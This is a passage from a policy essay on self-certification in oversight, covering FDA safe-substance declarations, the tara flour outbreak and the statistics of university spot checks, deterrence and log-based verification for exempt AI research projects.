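These figures come from companies that chose to notify the FDA. The agency assumes that companies have declared another 1,000 to 3,000 substances safe without filing a notice, a range it based on a 2011 estimate of 1,000. If the true number is 2,000, the middle of that range, and the same 2 to 21 percent lack support, that is about 40 to 420 substances. The FDA does not know whether companies that did not file have weaker evidence than those that did.

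In June 2022, 393 people fell ill and 133 of them went to hospital after eating a lentil and leek product that contained tara flour, an ingredient new to its maker, according to the consumer group CSPI in *FDA declares tara flour unsafe two years after outbreak*. The FDA did not decide until May 2024, almost two years later, that tara flour did not qualify as generally recognized as safe. CHLPI's *Ingesting Risk*, from a health law center at Harvard, reports that investigators found the flour to be the most likely cause of the illnesses, while the FDA states that it has found no evidence that it was. Whatever the cause, the flour lacked the status it needed, and the FDA examined that status only because people had become ill.

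In August 2026, the FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it of substances they declare safe themselves, with some exceptions. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026) sets a December 9 deadline for comments. Companies could report substances already in use through a shorter submission, which the law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) describes as essentially a notification of the facts and use.

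Ronholm and Hansen object that this submission would contain no safety data and that companies could start selling a new substance before filing anything. If a company never filed, the FDA would only consider that when choosing which substances to examine. The proposal should help with companies that were careless or misunderstood the standard, because the agency would see their reasoning, but it would do little about a company that wanted to hide a substance.

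The cost rule can be applied roughly to the proposal. The FDA estimates that a full notice takes a company 180 hours, or about $11,800 at the wage the agency uses for similar paperwork. If 2 percent of notices lacked a sufficient basis and the FDA caught every one, the benefits would exceed the companies' costs when the average unsupported substance did more than about $590,000 of harm. Including the agency's own staff time would raise that figure. An outbreak that puts 133 people in hospital probably costs more, but many substances with weak evidence may never make anyone ill. The FDA put the total cost of its proposal at about $10.5 million a year and wrote that it lacked the data to quantify the benefits.

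## Whether spot checks can catch wrong declarations

Supporters of self-certification accept that some declarations will be wrong, so they propose spot checks. The university lets researchers start at once and later examines a sample of the projects they declared exempt. These checks can show how often researchers misread the form, but they are much less likely to find the one project in several hundred that could do serious harm.

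### What a check involves

Suppose the student with the twenty volunteers has declared on the form that all of them are adults and that the model's answers are harmless. To check this, someone at the university pulls the form and asks for the evidence behind it, such as the recruitment message, the volunteers' dates of birth and the model's answers that they read. A second person, who hasn't seen the form's result, decides from the evidence whether the project was exempt. If the two conclusions differ, the university has to find out whether the student misunderstood a question, had a fact wrong or lied.

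The university may also have to stop the study and decide what happens to the data. If federal rules cover the study, the university has found its own noncompliance. OHRP (2009) lists its findings against institutions, including research that needed IRB review but went ahead without it, and cites letters to Boston University Medical Center and East Tennessee State University as examples. A university that expects such a letter has some reason to make its spot checks less thorough.

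Many universities already monitor studies after they begin. Rutgers University's *Post Approval Monitoring* (2025) covers exempt studies, including inactive ones, and researchers who use Irvine's self-determination tool agree to routine monitoring. But some of this monitoring lacks independent evidence and a second person's judgment. In the "Exempt Check-In" described in Florida State University's *Post Approval Compliance Monitoring*, the research team fills in a short checklist. Under the University of Illinois' *Post-Approval Monitoring*, the research team may audit its own project, and Iowa State University's *PI Self-Assessment* (2019) is a form for auditing one's own exempt study. A student who misunderstood a question on the original form will probably misunderstand it again in a self-check.

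Even an outside auditor can check the wrong thing. Ohio State University's *Five Questions with Meliha Rahmani* (2021) describes the aim of monitoring as finding out whether a study is running as the IRB approved it. A self-certified project has no approval to compare it with, so the auditor has to judge whether the project qualifies for exemption. The VA's auditors probably didn't do that.

Proper checks also take time. UNT Health's *Post Approval Monitoring for Human Subject Research Studies at HSC* expects most routine audits to take one to five days or less. If each check occupied one person for that long, 100 checks would take 100 to 500 working days. For comparison, the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Post-Approval Monitoring of Research* requires at least eight routine checks a year, all of non-exempt studies. Checking an exempt project should be quicker, since there is usually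 less to read.

### What random checks can measure

If a share *p* of declarations is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen declaration is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one wrong declaration is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When 10 percent of declarations are wrong, 29 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrong declaration. When 1 percent are wrong, it takes 299 checks to have the same chance. These figures assume a very large pool. In a pool of 2,000 declarations with 1 percent wrong, about 277 checks would be enough.

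Random checks measure common errors well. If a university checks 100 declarations and finds 10 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 5 and 18 percent. With 30 wrong out of 300, the range narrows to roughly 7 to 14 percent. That is precise enough to show whether researchers are struggling with the form. If the university rewrote the form and errors fell sharply, the next year's sample would show it.

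The estimate depends on the checkers being right. Suppose 1 percent of declarations are wrong, and checkers catch all of them but also wrongly flag 2 percent of the correct ones. In 100 checks, they will flag about three declarations, two of which are correct. A university should therefore have a third person review any disagreement before it counts the declaration as wrong or punishes anyone.

Spot checks can easily miss rare hazards. At a hypothetical university, researchers file 2,000 declarations a year, five of them for hazardous projects, and staff can check 100. If staff choose at random, they have about a 23 percent chance of checking at least one of the five. They would need about 900 checks to raise that chance to 95 percent. At 100 checks a year, it would take three years for the chance of having checked at least one hazardous project to exceed 50 percent.

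A clean result would also be weak evidence that the spot check had missed no hazardous projects. If all 100 declarations were correct, the university could be reasonably confident that fewer than about 3 percent of the 2,000 were wrong. But 3 percent of 2,000 is 60 projects, which could include all five of the hazardous ones.

### Aiming the checks

The same staff can catch more hazardous projects if they know which projects are more likely to be hazardous. Suppose the answers on the form flag 200 projects, including four of the five hazardous ones. The table compares ways of dividing the checks between flagged and unflagged projects, assuming that checkers recognize every hazardous project they examine.

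| Checks | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random from all 2,000 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 50 in the flagged group, 50 in the rest | 70% | 1 |
| 100 in the flagged group | 94% | 2 |
| All 200 in the flagged group | 100% | 4 |

Splitting the checks evenly triples the chance of finding at least one hazardous project, but it still misses four of the five on average. These figures also make the generous assumption that checkers recognize every hazardous project they examine. If they recognize only half, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 12 percent with random checks and 42 percent with the even split.

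These gains depend entirely on how well the flag picks out hazardous projects. Human subjects offices have experience choosing flags. UC Irvine, for example, bars a study from self-determination if it specifically recruits members of American Indian tribes or adults who may be unable to consent. A university could instead use features like these to choose which studies to check. For AI research, the flag might cover projects that fine-tune an open model on scientific text or give a program new tools. Nobody has shown that any such flag would capture four-fifths of the hazardous projects while covering only a tenth of the declarations. If the flagged group contained none of the five hazardous projects, the even split would find one only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

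That is a good reason to keep some random checks, even though the table seems to support doing all 100 checks in the flagged group. Only checks outside the group can reveal a hazard that the flag misses. Researchers who learn what triggers the flag may also shape their answers to avoid it. UNT Health allows both random and risk-based selection for its audits.

A university that checks both flagged and unflagged declarations has to weight each group by its share of all declarations when it reports its error rate. If 10 of 50 flagged declarations and 1 of 50 others are wrong, the raw error rate is 11 percent. But if only a tenth of all declarations are flagged, the best estimate for the whole university is 3.8 percent.

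### What it takes to deter a false declaration

Spot checks may also deter researchers from making false declarations that the checks would never have found. Deterrence can only work on researchers who know their answer is false, since someone who misread a question or relied on a wrong fact believes their answer is true.

Suppose a false declaration saves a researcher two weeks of waiting, and the chance of a check is 5 percent. The expected penalty is 5 percent of whatever the university imposes, so only a penalty worse than a forty-week delay will deter researchers who simply weigh what they stand to gain and lose. If checkers recognize only half of the false declarations they examine, the penalty must be worse than an eighty-week delay. It could need to be higher still for a researcher who expects the reviewers to refuse the project, because the lie then saves the whole project.

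Targeting the checks changes these figures. With the even split, a flagged project has a 25 percent chance of being checked, so the penalty needed is just over eight weeks. For the other 1,800 projects, the chance falls to 2.8 percent and the penalty needed rises to seventy-two weeks.

Penalties of that size are hard to believe in. When monitoring at Ohio State University shows that a study has departed from its approval, the office notifies the team and requires corrections from then on. This may be the right response to an honest slip, but it is a very light penalty for a dishonest researcher. The July 2026 federal policy on dangerous biology does have a large enough penalty, since losing five years of funding is far worse than losing forty weeks. But a university would probably hesitate to suspend a doctoral student for most of a year over a false answer about a rating study, and researchers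 would know this. If they expect the university to impose the penalty in only one proven case out of four, it has to be four times as large, or 160 weeks.

Withdrawing the right to self-certify would be a more credible penalty, because it needs no suspension and looks proportionate. A laboratory that starts ten projects a year and waits two weeks for each would lose forty weeks over two years, about as much as the example requires, or less if some of the waits overlapped. The penalty would not deter a student on a last project before graduation.

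Heavy penalties would defeat the purpose of self-certification if they frightened honest researchers into asking for review, but a researcher who weighs the expected loss probably has little reason to ask. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a declaration is mistaken, and faces a 5 percent chance of a check and a forty-week penalty. The expected loss is one-fifth of a week, while waiting for review takes two weeks. Even with a five-year penalty, asking for review makes sense only when the chance of a mistake is above about 15 percent, and a university may well want to see projects that doubtful.

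But few people weigh a threat to their career this way, and at Irvine even a confirmation email made researchers hold back. A university could calm such fears by reserving heavy penalties for answers the researcher knew were false, and by promising not to punish anyone who reports a mistake before a check finds it. It would then have to prove what the researcher knew, which is another reason to ask researchers for facts rather than forecasts.

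### Evidence from Danish taxpayers

Tax authorities have the same problem on a much larger scale, because they rely on what people declare and can audit only a few of them. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analyzed an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. Auditors thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, randomly chosen people from both halves received letters threatening an audit.

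The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the authorities, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income in Denmark. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income, but had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was little left to correct.

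The experiment therefore gives some support to spot checks, since people who had been audited or expected an audit changed what they declared. But an independent record worked better, and it worked without an audit or the threat of one. *How Can Scandinavians Tax So Much?* (Kleven, 2014) attributes low tax evasion across Scandinavia to wide third-party reporting.

Kleven and colleagues also used jumps in the Danish tax schedule to estimate how much evasion increases when a higher tax rate makes cheating more profitable. Evasion on self-reported income increased only slightly. If researchers behave similarly, shortening the wait for review may reduce false declarations less than obtaining an independent record of the facts would. This is a guess, since a taxpayer cheats to save money and a researcher would cheat to save time. Tax auditors also look for a sum of money, while a checker may have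 to decide whether a model's answer was harmless.

### Confirming answers from computer records

Spot checks are easier in machine learning than in survey research because much of the work leaves records that someone other than the researcher keeps. A university could check several answers on the revised eight-question form against these records.

| Answer on the form | Record that could confirm it | What the record would miss |
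|---|---|---|
| Training stays under the compute limit | Job logs from the university's cluster | Training on rented or private machines |
| The team won't modify a listed model or give it new tools | The provider's access records | Open weights that the team copied from elsewhere |
| No training on listed hazardous material | File lists and automatic scans of the training data | Data that the team keeps on its own machines |
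| No program can reach outside the test environment | Network traffic logs | An open connection that no program has used yet |
| Nobody outside the team will receive the weights | Searches of public repositories | Private transfers |

A program could make these comparisons for all 2,000 declarations, so every answer the records cover would be checked. A much smaller penalty would then be enough to deter false answers, because a researcher who is certain to be caught gains nothing if the penalty outweighs the two weeks saved. If the program raised a false alarm on 2 percent of honest declarations, staff would have about 40 cases a year to look into, less than half the work of 100 spot checks. The program could also catch honest factual errors. In the cyber tests that Anthropic wrongly believed were closed, traffic logs might have revealed the open connection months earlier.

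The records have to be independent of the researcher, as an employer's wage report is independent of the employee. Logs kept by the cluster's staff meet this condition. A code repository that the team controls is closer to a self-report, because the team can usually delete files and rewrite the change history. Small projects can also easily avoid the cluster. A single rented chip performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the virology student's fine-tuning run in a little over an hour.

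Logs also don't show what a project is for. A student who trains a model to sort virology abstracts by year and one who trains a model to advise on laboratory methods might use the same starting model, the same papers and about the same amount of compute. To tell the projects apart, someone has to read a description of each and perhaps try the finished model. Logs are also not enough to judge whether a new method for training agents would help a criminal.

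Automatically scanning every team's files and network traffic would also reduce researchers' privacy, because the office would see far more of their work than an IRB does when it reads an application. People who already complain of ethics creep would have good reason to object. The university could partly address their objection by checking only the facts that the form asks about.

### Checking before release

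Once a team has posted a model's weights, staff can't recall the copies, even if they later find the error. Suppose each team with a hazardous project in the worked case publishes its weights three months after declaring the project exempt, and staff check at random times during the year after the declaration. Three-quarters of the checks would then come too late. The chance of finding at least one hazardous project before release would fall from 23 percent to about 6 percent with random checks, and from 70 percent to about 23 percent with the even split.

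Supporters of self-certification can reply that the university should check projects between declaration and release. Researchers would still start work as soon as they filed the form, but they would have to give notice, perhaps ten working days ahead, before sharing weights or publishing a way to remove safeguards. A checker would examine the project in that time. The delay would matter little to a team still writing its paper. The checker could also try out the finished model, which no reviewer can do at the start.

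Examining every project that plans such a release might not take many more checks than random selection. If 120 of the 2,000 projects planned one, including three of the five hazardous projects, examining all 120 would reach those three. Random selection in the worked case used 100 checks and reached an average of 0.25 hazardous projects.

For these projects, the institution would again decide, though on release rather than on starting the work. A supporter of self-certification could accept that, since researchers could still start without waiting. The arrangement depends on teams giving notice before release. Anyone can upload a model in a few minutes, and a university that searches public repositories for its researchers' models will find an unannounced one only after others have been able to copy it. The university therefore still needs to deter unannounced public releases, though they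 are at least easy to prove.

Some projects can cause harm before anything is released. An agent with access to live websites can do damage on its first run, so the university would have to check such a project before the team switches the agent on.
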